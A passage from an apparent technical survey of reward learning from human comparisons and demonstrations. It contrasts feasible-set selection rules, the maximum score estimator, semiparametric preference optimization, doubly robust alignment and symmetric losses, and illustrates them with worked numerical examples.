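$$\hat r\in\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\; r\cdot(\bar d_e-d_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the feasible set, $\bar d_e$ is the demonstrators' average occupancy measure and $d_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline's. In 2024, Kim and colleagues used a policy that acts at random as the baseline because it is unlikely to be optimal. For chatbots, the 2026 paper suggests using the language model before fine-tuning.

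The rule assumes that the baseline is clearly worse than the demonstrators and that the difference between them shows what matters. The rule can therefore reward the demonstrators' shared mistakes, as in the junction example. Because the objective is linear, a linear program can always find a maximum at a corner of the set, so the chosen reward tends to be extreme.

At a corner, other policies may tie with the demonstrator's. Kim and colleagues prove that with an optimal demonstrator, a reward from the interior of the set avoids such ties. Only policies that stay within the state-action pairs the demonstrator uses are then optimal. To get a similar effect with several imperfect demonstrators, they require a margin $\delta$ on every pair that no demonstrator visited:

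$$V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-r(s,a)\ge\delta.$$

A policy that spends a share $\alpha$ of its discounted time on such pairs then falls short of the best policy by at least $\delta\alpha$ minus the smallest declared limit. With the limit of 0.1 from the experiments and $\alpha=0.5$, this bound guarantees a loss only if $\delta$ is above 0.2. Using the margin means assuming that whatever nobody tried is bad, which is doubtful if all the demonstrators overlooked the same good option.

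A maximum-margin rule instead makes the narrowest preference as wide as possible. For comparisons with feature differences $x_n$ (chosen minus rejected), it solves

$$\max_{\|w\|\le1}\;\min_n\; w\cdot x_n.$$

For demonstrations, $x_n$ is the difference between the demonstrator's features and those of an alternative policy. Kim and colleagues trace this use to Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich's 2006 work on maximum margin planning. The rule assumes that no observed choice was between nearly equal options. Its result also depends on the units of the features, because rescaling one feature changes which preference has the smallest margin.

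### Centres of the set

Another option is to choose a point in the middle, but a set has several middles. If the constraints are $a_i\cdot w\le b_i$, the analytic centre is the point that minimizes

$$-\sum_i\log(b_i-a_i\cdot w).$$

Each term grows without limit as $w$ approaches the boundary of its constraint, so the centre stays away from every boundary. Shi and Knox choose the next question so that its boundary passes through this centre. When questions are expensive, they recommend using a related point, the volumetric centre, because each answer then removes more of the set. Their method returns the remaining region of weights, so the user must still choose a point in it, but the choice matters little once the region is small.

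The centroid is the average of all the rewards in the set. Another 2025 paper by Lazzati and Metelli, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, gives a reason to use it. Let $J^\pi(r)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and let $q(r)$ be the weight that engineers give to each feasible reward. The average loss of a policy $\pi'$ is

$$\int q(r)\Big[\max_\pi J^\pi(r)-J^{\pi'}(r)\Big]dr=\text{constant}-J^{\pi'}\Big(\int q(r)\,r\,dr\Big).$$

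The equality holds because return is linear in the reward and the first term doesn't depend on $\pi'$. Minimizing the average loss is therefore the same as optimizing the average reward.

The result depends on the weights $q(r)$. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others. Suppose a robot can turn left and finish its trip, or turn right and then choose between two roads that both finish it. If the four moves have independent rewards, each equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, turning right is best about 64% of the time (ignoring discounting). Turning right has an advantage because the robot can then take the better of two roads.

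Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the value function and of each action's shortfall from the best action. They choose the limits so that each deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of the rewards. The shares are equal in the demonstrator's environment but may differ in a new one.

With these weights, the centroid has a simple formula. For an optimal demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, it is, up to rescaling,

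$$r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the demonstrator takes action }a\text{ in state }s,\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

in every state the demonstrator visits. In the other states, their algorithm gives each of the $A$ actions a reward of $1/A$. If the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, the centroid is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes the action.

The first formula takes little data to estimate because each state the demonstrator visits only has to appear in the data once. If the demonstrator visits 20 states, each with a probability of at least 10% per trajectory, 60 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence.

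Choosing these weights also involves a substantial assumption, because the formula then rewards copying the demonstrator's actions wherever they lead. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a 10-by-10 grid after reversing the direction in which each arrow action moved the robot. The resulting policy closely resembled one designed to copy the demonstrator's visits to states and actions. If the demonstrator had pressed "right" to reach a charger, the formula would still reward the robot for pressing "right" in those cells, even though doing so now moves it away from the charger.

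### Acting for the worst reward in the set

The method in Lazzati and Metelli's robustness paper starts from the intended use of the learned reward, called the application, and requires no weights over rewards. An application consists of a set of possible outputs $x$ and a loss $L(r,x)$, which measures how bad it is to choose $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. For planning, $x$ is a policy and the loss is how far its return falls below that of the best policy. For judging how much someone prefers one policy to another, $x$ is a number and the loss is its distance from the true difference in return.

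The usual procedure takes any feasible reward and chooses the output that would be best if that reward were true. The robust procedure chooses the output whose largest possible loss is smallest:

$$x^*\in\arg\min_x\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;L(r,x).$$

Lazzati and Metelli call the resulting worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the application. It measures how much harm the ambiguity can cause. Skalse and colleagues earlier considered only whether all feasible rewards lead to the same output, which doesn't distinguish harmless differences in output from serious ones.

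For example, suppose the set contains two rewards for three actions, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0.9,1,0)$. They disagree about the best action, but always taking the first loses at most 0.1. Taking the second action one time in 11 reduces the worst-case loss slightly, to 0.091. (The paper recommends taking the first two actions equally often, but this would lose 0.5 under the first reward.)

The robust choice can be an action that is not the only best action under any feasible reward. If the feasible rewards are $(1,0,0.5)$, $(0,1,0.5)$ and all mixtures of the two, choosing the third action never loses more than 0.5, while choosing the first or second can lose 1. A learner that must output a reward would then do best to output one outside the feasible set that makes the third action the only best one.

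The worst-case rule can be very cautious because it puts avoiding the largest loss ahead of doing well on average. Lazzati and Metelli's centroid paper also notes that using the rule for planning is generally computationally hard, because finding the worst reward means maximizing a convex function. The robustness paper solves an easier case.

### What Rob-ReL computes

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much someone prefers one policy to another. It accepts comparisons of trajectories, comparisons of whole policies, and demonstrations with declared limits on the demonstrators' suboptimality. It treats every comparison as correct, with no slack.

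Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ record how often the two policies visit each state and action at each step. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest differences in return that the feasible set allows:

$$m=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}r\cdot(d_1-d_2),\qquad M=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}r\cdot(d_1-d_2).$$

Rob-ReL returns the midpoint $(M+m)/2$, which minimizes the maximum distance to $m$ and $M$, so the worst-case error is $(M-m)/2$. Finding $m$ and $M$ takes the same two optimizations used earlier to test whether a comparison was open, meaning that feasible rewards disagree about it. Rob-ReL solves them by repeatedly adjusting the reward and a set of penalties for violated constraints.

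In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the policies' visits and the dynamics in the demonstrators' environments from samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error is at most the uninformativeness plus $\epsilon$, and its estimate of the uninformativeness is also within $\epsilon$. If $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps, the number of trajectories it needs from each policy is at most of the order of

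$$\frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\xi^2}\log\frac1\delta,$$

ignoring other logarithmic factors. Learning the dynamics takes up to about $S$ times as many.

The guarantee requires some reward to satisfy every constraint by a positive margin $\xi$. This requirement excludes a demonstrator with a declared limit of zero, because no reward can make the demonstrator better than optimal. It also excludes contradictory comparisons, as a negative slack does.

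The experiment simulates a person called Alice, who assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to driving over a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The learner must estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference in return between these policies is 0.39. The learner receives one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, all consistent with Alice's reward.

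Rob-ReL found that the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. It returned 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the six pieces of evidence don't establish which policy Alice prefers. The experiment used the exact policies and dynamics, so it illustrates the rule but doesn't test the sampling guarantee.

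### Different choices from the same set

The two earlier answers about accuracy and politeness restrict the weights to a cone with edges through (1, 1) and (2, 1). If no weight may exceed 1, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5).

Suppose the chatbot must choose between a blunt response and a gentle one that is seven units less accurate but ten units more polite. The gentle response scores 3 higher with weights (1, 1) and 2 lower with weights (1, 0.5), so the feasible set doesn't determine which response is better. The table shows what each rule does. For the analytic centre, it uses Shi and Knox's default limits of 0 and 1 on each weight.

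| Rule | Weights (accuracy, politeness) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap over a baseline that is one unit less accurate and one unit less polite than the demonstrators | (1, 1) | Gentle, by 3 |
| Largest gap over a baseline that is one unit less accurate and one unit more polite | (1, 0.5) | Blunt, by 2 |
| Maximum margin, rescaled | (1, 0.67) | Blunt, by 0.33 |
| Analytic centre | (0.74, 0.55) | Gentle, by 0.31 |
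| Centroid | (0.67, 0.5) | Gentle, by 0.33 |
| Smallest worst-case loss | None | Gentle, which can lose 2, while blunt can lose 3 |

Small details can reverse these choices. Dividing each feature difference by its length moves the maximum-margin weights to (1, 0.72), which favours the gentle response. Listing the evaluator's first answer twice leaves the feasible set unchanged but moves the analytic centre to (0.80, 0.53), which favours the blunt response. Shi and Knox's algorithm never repeats a question, but other redundant constraints can also move the centre.

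The choice also depends on the scale of the rewards, which no comparison can determine. Engineers could describe the same possible preferences by fixing the weight on politeness at 1 and letting the weight on accuracy vary from 1 to 2. The gentle response could then lose up to 4 and the blunt one still only 3, so the worst-case rule would switch to the blunt response. The centroid would switch too, because the average weights would be 1.5 on accuracy and 1 on politeness.

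### Is a feasible set free of a model?

The 2024 and 2026 papers by Kim and colleagues describe their methods as free of a model. This is true of the constraints, which contain no preference curve. But people use the final reward, and the selection rule determines which option that reward favours in every comparison the feasible set leaves open. With positive slack for comparisons, or positive limits for every demonstrator, the set alone does not determine any ranking, so the evidence affects the result only through the way the rule uses the constraints.

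Some selection rules give the same result as fitting a probability model. The maximum-margin weights in the table have a ratio of 3 to 2, the same ratio that a Bradley-Terry fit with a small penalty approached on these two answers. In general, when some reward fits every answer, the penalized Bradley-Terry fit approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks, provided both measure the size of the weights the same way. An engineer who rejects the logistic curve and maximizes the margin instead can therefore end up with nearly the same ranking as the Bradley-Terry fit.

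The centroid of the zero-slack feasible set is also the average reward after a Bayesian update, if the evaluator is greedy and all rewards start out equally likely. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each reward according to how well it predicts the answers. With a greedy evaluator, a reward that contradicts an answer gets probability zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. The remaining rewards are therefore still equally likely, so their average is the centroid.

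Defenders of feasible sets can reply that every method has to decide the comparisons that the evaluator's answers leave open, and that a feasible set at least identifies them. The scores from a Bradley-Terry fit rank the responses without showing whether the answers required that ranking. With the feasible set, the engineer can see that the gentle response's lead over the other could be anywhere from −2 to 3, and can then ask the evaluator to compare the two or have the chatbot leave the decision to a person.

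A feasible set has the advantage of showing a range of possible rewards, though a confidence set around a likelihood estimate does too. This advantage is lost if engineers select one reward and pass only that reward to the next stage of training.

The range is reliable only if the constraints are true. Lazzati and Metelli note that a stricter assumption about the demonstrator, such as perfect optimality, shrinks the set and so reduces the calculated worst-case loss. The calculation leaves out any error caused by a wrong assumption or a mistaken answer. For example, if the evaluator's second answer was a mistake and the true weights are (1, 0.33), choosing the gentle response loses 3.67, although the largest possible loss calculated from the feasible set is 2.

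## Estimators that leave the preference curve unspecified

Feasible sets don't require assuming a logistic preference curve, but engineers then have to choose one reward from the set. Since the 1970s, econometricians have developed estimators that also leave the curve unspecified and, under suitable conditions, still return a single answer.

### Maximum score

Charles Manski introduced the maximum score estimator in 1975 and analysed it further in 1985. Applied to comparisons, it picks the reward that agrees with as many answers as possible:

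$$\hat r\in\arg\max_r\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[G_r(\tau_n^{\text{chosen}})>G_r(\tau_n^{\text{rejected}})\big].$$

Each answer counts equally, however large the predicted gap between the options. The method assumes only that evaluators choose the better option more than half the time. According to *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011), the errors may depend on the options in an unknown and very general way. For example, evaluators could be wrong 5% of the time about short responses and 45% of the time about long ones.

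In the earlier accuracy and politeness example where the evaluator answered wrongly 10% of the time, both maximum likelihood and the total-slack program got half of all questions wrong. Maximum score would get every kind of question right, because the true weights match 90% of that evaluator's answers and the maximum-likelihood weights match only 50%.

The mix of questions also matters less. If some available reward matches the majority on every pair, it agrees with more answers than any reward that gets a pair wrong, however rare that pair is. In the A-B-C example with groups of 60% and 40%, maximum score always ranks A, the majority's favourite, first, given enough answers about each pair. The method fails when most answers to a question are wrong, for example because a bias towards long responses reverses the majority.

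This robust estimator is hard to compute and converges slowly. Its objective is a step function, so it isn't concave and its slope can't be used to improve the reward. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) attributes the slow convergence to these steps. The error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons instead of the usual four.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, simulated choices that depend on two normally distributed features. With 1,000 choices, maximum score typically missed the direction of the weights by 14 degrees and a logistic fit by 6. At the cube-root rate, maximum score would need about 14,000 choices to match that logistic fit. The simulated errors were logistic, so the experiment shows how much accuracy maximum score loses when the logistic curve is correct.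 Liu and colleagues also prove that the logistic fit still recovers the direction when the curve is wrong, under the elliptical condition described earlier.

### When maximum score returns a set

Maximum score identifies a single direction only if the questions are varied enough. According to *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019), Manski's proof requires that at least one feature vary continuously over a large range and that no feature be redundant.

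The accuracy and politeness example doesn't qualify because it has only three kinds of question. Any weights between the directions (1, 1) and (5, −1), including some that penalize politeness, match all three majorities. This cone would also be the zero-slack feasible set if the evaluator never made mistakes. With unlimited data, maximum score therefore returns that same set even though this evaluator does make mistakes.

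*Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2026) analyses a further problem, caused by exact ties. Suppose evaluators split evenly when one response is a unit more accurate and two units less polite than the other. If even splits occur only at equal reward, accuracy must have exactly twice the weight of politeness. Maximum score can't use this information, because ranking either response higher agrees with half the answers in the long run. In any finite sample, one response gets more votes by chance, so the estimated set includes only weights that rank that response higher.

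Even with more data, the estimate keeps switching sides at random. The true weights lie on the border of the estimated set whichever side the estimate falls on, but weights off the line belong to the set at most half the time. Khan and colleagues therefore estimate how often each candidate belongs to the set, borders included, and keep the candidates that belong more often than a threshold set between 50% and 100%. They prove that this recovers the correct set under their conditions.

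### Learning the curve together with the reward

Semiparametric methods make a stronger assumption than maximum score and can recover more. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies them to language models. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_0$, the assumption is

$$P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=F\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big),$$

where $F$ is an unknown curve that never decreases. It must be the same for every question, so evaluators who are more careless with long responses violate the assumption even if the majority is always right.

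An estimator can learn the preference curve because reward gaps add up. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. Bradley-Terry would predict 84% for the last pair. An estimator that leaves the curve unspecified can instead fit all three percentages. The first two gaps are equal because both pairs have the same percentage, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. The curve therefore reaches 70% at one gap and 80% at double that gap. With enough overlapping comparisons, only the overall scale of the reward remains unknown.

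Kallus doesn't fit a separate reward. The goal is a policy $\pi$ that earns as much reward as possible within a budget for its KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the chatbot before this training. For the best such policy $\pi^*$,

$$\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)}{\beta}=\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)},$$

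where the number $\beta$ depends on the budget. DPO puts this difference of logarithms into the logistic curve. Kallus leaves the curve free, which makes the unknown $\beta$ harmless, since stretching the curve has the same effect. After training, engineers rescale the policy to meet the budget.

One of the method's three versions, Profiled SPO (PSPO), sorts the comparisons by predicted gap and fits the non-decreasing curve that makes the answers most probable. For example, if four equal groups in order of gap have win rates of 55%, 70%, 64% and 90%, the fit replaces the middle two with their average, 67%. Training then holds the curve fixed while it adjusts the policy, refits the curve and repeats.

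Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates the curve from the win rate among comparisons with similar predicted gaps. An error in this estimate has only a second-order effect on the policy, so halving the error cuts its effect to about a quarter. The objective has the same value for a reward and its negative, so a last step checks that larger predicted gaps correspond to more wins.

Ranking SPO (RSPO) does not require the preference curve to be specified. It takes two comparisons, one in which the evaluator chose the first response and one in which the evaluator chose the second. It then tries to make the first response's predicted lead over the second larger in the comparison where the first was chosen. Because RSPO compares leads with each other, it learns about their sizes, while maximum score checks only whether each lead is above zero.

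### What the semiparametric guarantees require

Kallus proves that PSPO converges to the best policy but gives no rate. For simple policy classes, the errors of OSPO and RSPO shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, which is faster than the rate for the maximum score estimator. Convergence can be much slower for richer classes. In one of Kallus's examples, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with RSPO.

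These theorems assume that the policy class contains the best policy and that training finds the exact optimum of the objective, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. The rate theorems also require the curve to keep rising across the whole range of gaps. This excludes the greedy evaluator and the tired evaluator who is right 95% of the time, because their curves are flat on both sides of zero.

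The PSPO theorem as printed omits this condition but needs something like it, because a greedy evaluator's answers depend only on the order of the rewards, not on the spacing between them. A semiparametric fit to those answers therefore recovers only the order, as a feasible set does.

### Tests with a shifted curve

In Kallus's simulations, the true curve was the average of two logistic curves shifted equally far left and right, as if half the evaluators had a fixed bias towards the first response and half towards the second. With the largest shift, 1.5, people prefer the better option only 56% of the time at a gap of 1, but 94% at a gap of 2.

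Kallus ran the experiment 1,000 times, each time training a small neural network on 1,000 comparisons among ten actions. All the methods did well with no shift. DPO got worse as the shift grew, and OSPO did best throughout. PSPO did worse than OSPO, but the shift barely affected it. RSPO was robust to small shifts but not large ones, because the practical version replaces its step function with a logistic loss that the theorem doesn't cover.

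A second experiment used the language model Qwen3-0.6B and 5,000 prompts, and a public reward model represented people's true preferences. DPO again deteriorated as the shift grew. The three alternatives deteriorated less, though OSPO and PSPO were unstable and RSPO was the steadiest. Kallus ran only four replications and advises reading the results qualitatively. In both experiments, all the answers came from one reward and one shared curve. The results therefore support the method when its assumption holds, but don't show how it performs when evaluators want different things.

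### Improving a policy by majority vote

A policy can also be improved without estimating the reward or the preference curve. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) changes a policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, runs the old and new versions, and has evaluators vote on which behaved better. If the new version wins the majority of votes, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction. Otherwise, it moves them the opposite way. If the curve is smooth, symmetric and always rising, with a positive slope at zero, the method provably converges towards a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, up to a limit set by how well evaluators can tell similar policies apart.

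Part of that limit arises because a policy can win most votes and still earn less on average. Suppose one policy always earns 4, and another earns 15 in 40% of runs and nothing in the rest. The second averages 6, but a greedy evaluator who compares single runs prefers the first 60% of the time. To address this, the theory has evaluators compare the average returns of large batches, although Zhang and Ying concede that people may not judge large batches accurately.

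The experiments tested single runs on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The main competing method, ZPG, converts votes into reward gaps with the logistic curve. The table gives the final returns, averaged over 50 runs, when the evaluator's true curve was logistic and when it was a straight line cut off at 0 and 1.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic → linear | Hopper, logistic → linear |
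|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 → 1,542 | 3,055 → 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 → 1,346 | 3,079 → 2,831 |
| Fitted reward, then standard training | 9 → −37 | 195 → 195 |

ZPG was slightly better with the right curve and clearly worse with the wrong one. Zhang and Ying explain that with the wrong curve, ZPG still steps in the right direction but by the wrong amount, so a lower learning rate might recover much of the lost performance. The fitted reward failed even with the right curve, so its results reveal little about misspecification.

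### Correcting one model with another

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, keep a preference model but correct its mistakes. They estimate how often people would prefer a new policy's responses to those of the reference policy, which in their setting wrote all the responses in the data. For a comparison of $Y_1$ with $Y_2$, let $Z$ be 1 if the evaluator chose $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat g$ be the model's predicted preference probability. The estimate averages the following over all comparisons:

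$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,Y_a)\big]+\frac12(w_1-w_2)\big[Z-\hat g(Y_1,Y_2)\big],\qquad w_a=\frac{\pi(Y_a)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_a)}.$$

The first part is the model's prediction. The second measures the model's errors on real answers and reweights them to match the responses the new policy would give.

Suppose the reference policy writes A or B with equal probability and the new policy always writes A. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the new policy's true win rate against the reference policy is 55%, because both write A half the time and a tie counts as half a win. A preference model that wrongly predicts that 90% of people prefer A gives an estimate of 70%. With the right weights, the correction subtracts 15 points, giving 55%. If the preference model is right, its errors average zero, so the weights don't matter. If the preference model is wrong and the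 weights are also wrong, for example because the engineers believe the reference policy writes A 80% of the time, the estimate is 61%.

Xu and colleagues prove that the bias is at most proportional to the product of the two models' errors, so either model can be wrong as long as the other is right. The proof requires bounded weights, but in practice the weights can become very large, so the algorithm caps them, which can bring some bias back.

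The method estimates its target robustly, but the target is much like a Borda count. In the A-B-C example, if the reference policy produces the three responses equally often, the best policy produces B, the same response that ordinary maximum likelihood favors when all pairs are equally common.

In a test with film reviews, Xu and colleagues replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with an untuned model, or both. The estimate became accurate with enough data if either part was right, but if both were wrong, it barely improved beyond 800 comparisons.

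The evidence about wrong preference models in chatbot training comes mainly from the HH-RLHF dataset. On that dataset, the method roughly matched DPO. It beat PPO, the standard algorithm for optimizing a fitted reward, in 57% of comparisons when both used the same Bradley-Terry reward. Its gains were larger on TL;DR, where it won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO, but that experiment mainly tests a wrong reference policy.

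### Losses that ignore random flips

Some methods aim only for the right order. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$, where $z$ is the chosen option's predicted lead. If evaluators flip a share $\varepsilon$ of their answers at random, the expected loss becomes

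$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K.$$

For $\varepsilon$ below one half, the same reward minimizes the loss with and without flips. One such loss, the sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^z)$, is a smooth version of counting wrong answers, so minimizing it is close to maximum score estimation. Like the maximum score objective, it isn't convex.

The experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. The true reward for each image was its digit, and a Bradley-Terry evaluator compared the images in each pair. The table shows how often the learned reward ranked new pairs correctly.

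| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp (symmetric, flat beyond a margin) | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged (symmetric, $1-z$) | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |

Randomly flipping labels doesn't change the ranking that a flexible logistic fit learns from unlimited data, as shown earlier. The logistic loss probably did worse here because the network overfitted 10,000 noisy examples over 100 passes. When Nishimori and colleagues trained a chatbot on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 60.7%, compared with 55.5% for DPO. More than half of that 5.2-point advantage also appeared without flipped labels.

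They also give a proof that a broad class of losses, including the hinge loss, recovers the true order. The proof assumes that each pair's reward gap can vary independently, but the gaps must add up across pairs, which is why the hinge loss tied two unequal options in an earlier example. The conclusion holds for the sigmoid and ramp losses when each option has its own reward, because any correctly ordered reward with large enough gaps brings these losses as low as possible. The unhinged loss is convex but has no minimum unless something limits the rewards. With a norm bound, it scores each option by the number of comparisons the option wins minus the number it loses. It therefore picks the wrong option in the example with 990 comparisons of one pair and 10 of the other, as maximum likelihood did.

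Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to flips that are more common in one direction, and give the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. The extension fails for this example because favouring one model, like favouring long responses, can reverse a majority. It works for a bias towards whichever response appears first, if the order is random.

### Is the right order enough?

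In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that a reward only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to identify good ones. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, given that response alone, and using the classifier's score as the reward. If the scores put a pair in the wrong order, the classifier must have misjudged at least one of the two responses, so reducing its errors also limits ranking errors.

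With enough data, the classifier learns each response's win rate, which depends on the strength of the opponents it faced. Suppose an evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry model and the true rewards of A, B and C are 6, 5 and 0. If A meets only B, A wins 73% of the time. If B meets C nine times as often as it meets A, B wins 92% of the time and gets a higher score than A. Maximum likelihood would recover the right order from the same answers. The classifier does rank the options correctly in the example with 990 and 10 comparisons, because the best option won all its comparisons and the second best won 99%.

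Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets and six levels of label noise. They concluded that classifiers are an effective and more flexible alternative.

Knowing the correct order of the responses is enough to pick the best of several. Nishimori and colleagues prove that it is also enough to improve on the reference policy under the usual KL penalty, though the improved policy may not be the best possible one. Suppose the better response is ahead by 10 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another. A chatbot that can diverge only so far from the reference policy should change its behaviour mainly on the first prompt, but it can't tell from the order alone which gap is larger. The size of the gaps also matters when an action has uncertain outcomes, as in the earlier example.

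### Assumptions and results compared

The table assumes that all answers reflect one reward. The column on convexity applies when that reward is linear in its parameters.

| Method | Assumption about the curve | Assumption about errors | Convex? | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic likelihood | Exactly logistic | Their rate falls with the gap as the curve predicts | Yes | Order and strength if the curve is right |
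| Hard constraints | None | None larger than the slack | Yes | With zero slack, only the order that the answers imply |
| Hinge-loss program | None | The better option wins most answers | Yes | Order, but with possible ties, and reversals if the reward is restricted |
| Maximum score | Above 50% for the better option, and may differ between questions | Less than half of the answers to any question are wrong | No | Order of the compared pairs, and strength up to scale if the reward is linear and the features are rich enough |
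| Semiparametric fit | Unknown, never decreasing and the same for all questions | Their rate depends only on the gap | No | Order, and strength up to scale if the curve keeps rising |
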